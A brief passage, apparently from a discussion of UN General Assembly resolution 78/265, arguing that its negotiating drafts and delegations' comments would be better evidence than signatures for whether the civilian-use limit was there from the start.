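Negotiating records would be better evidence than more signatures. The drafts of resolution 78/265 circulated before March 2024 could show whether the civilian limit was there from the start, and delegations' comments on them could show whether China or anyone else made it a condition of their support.
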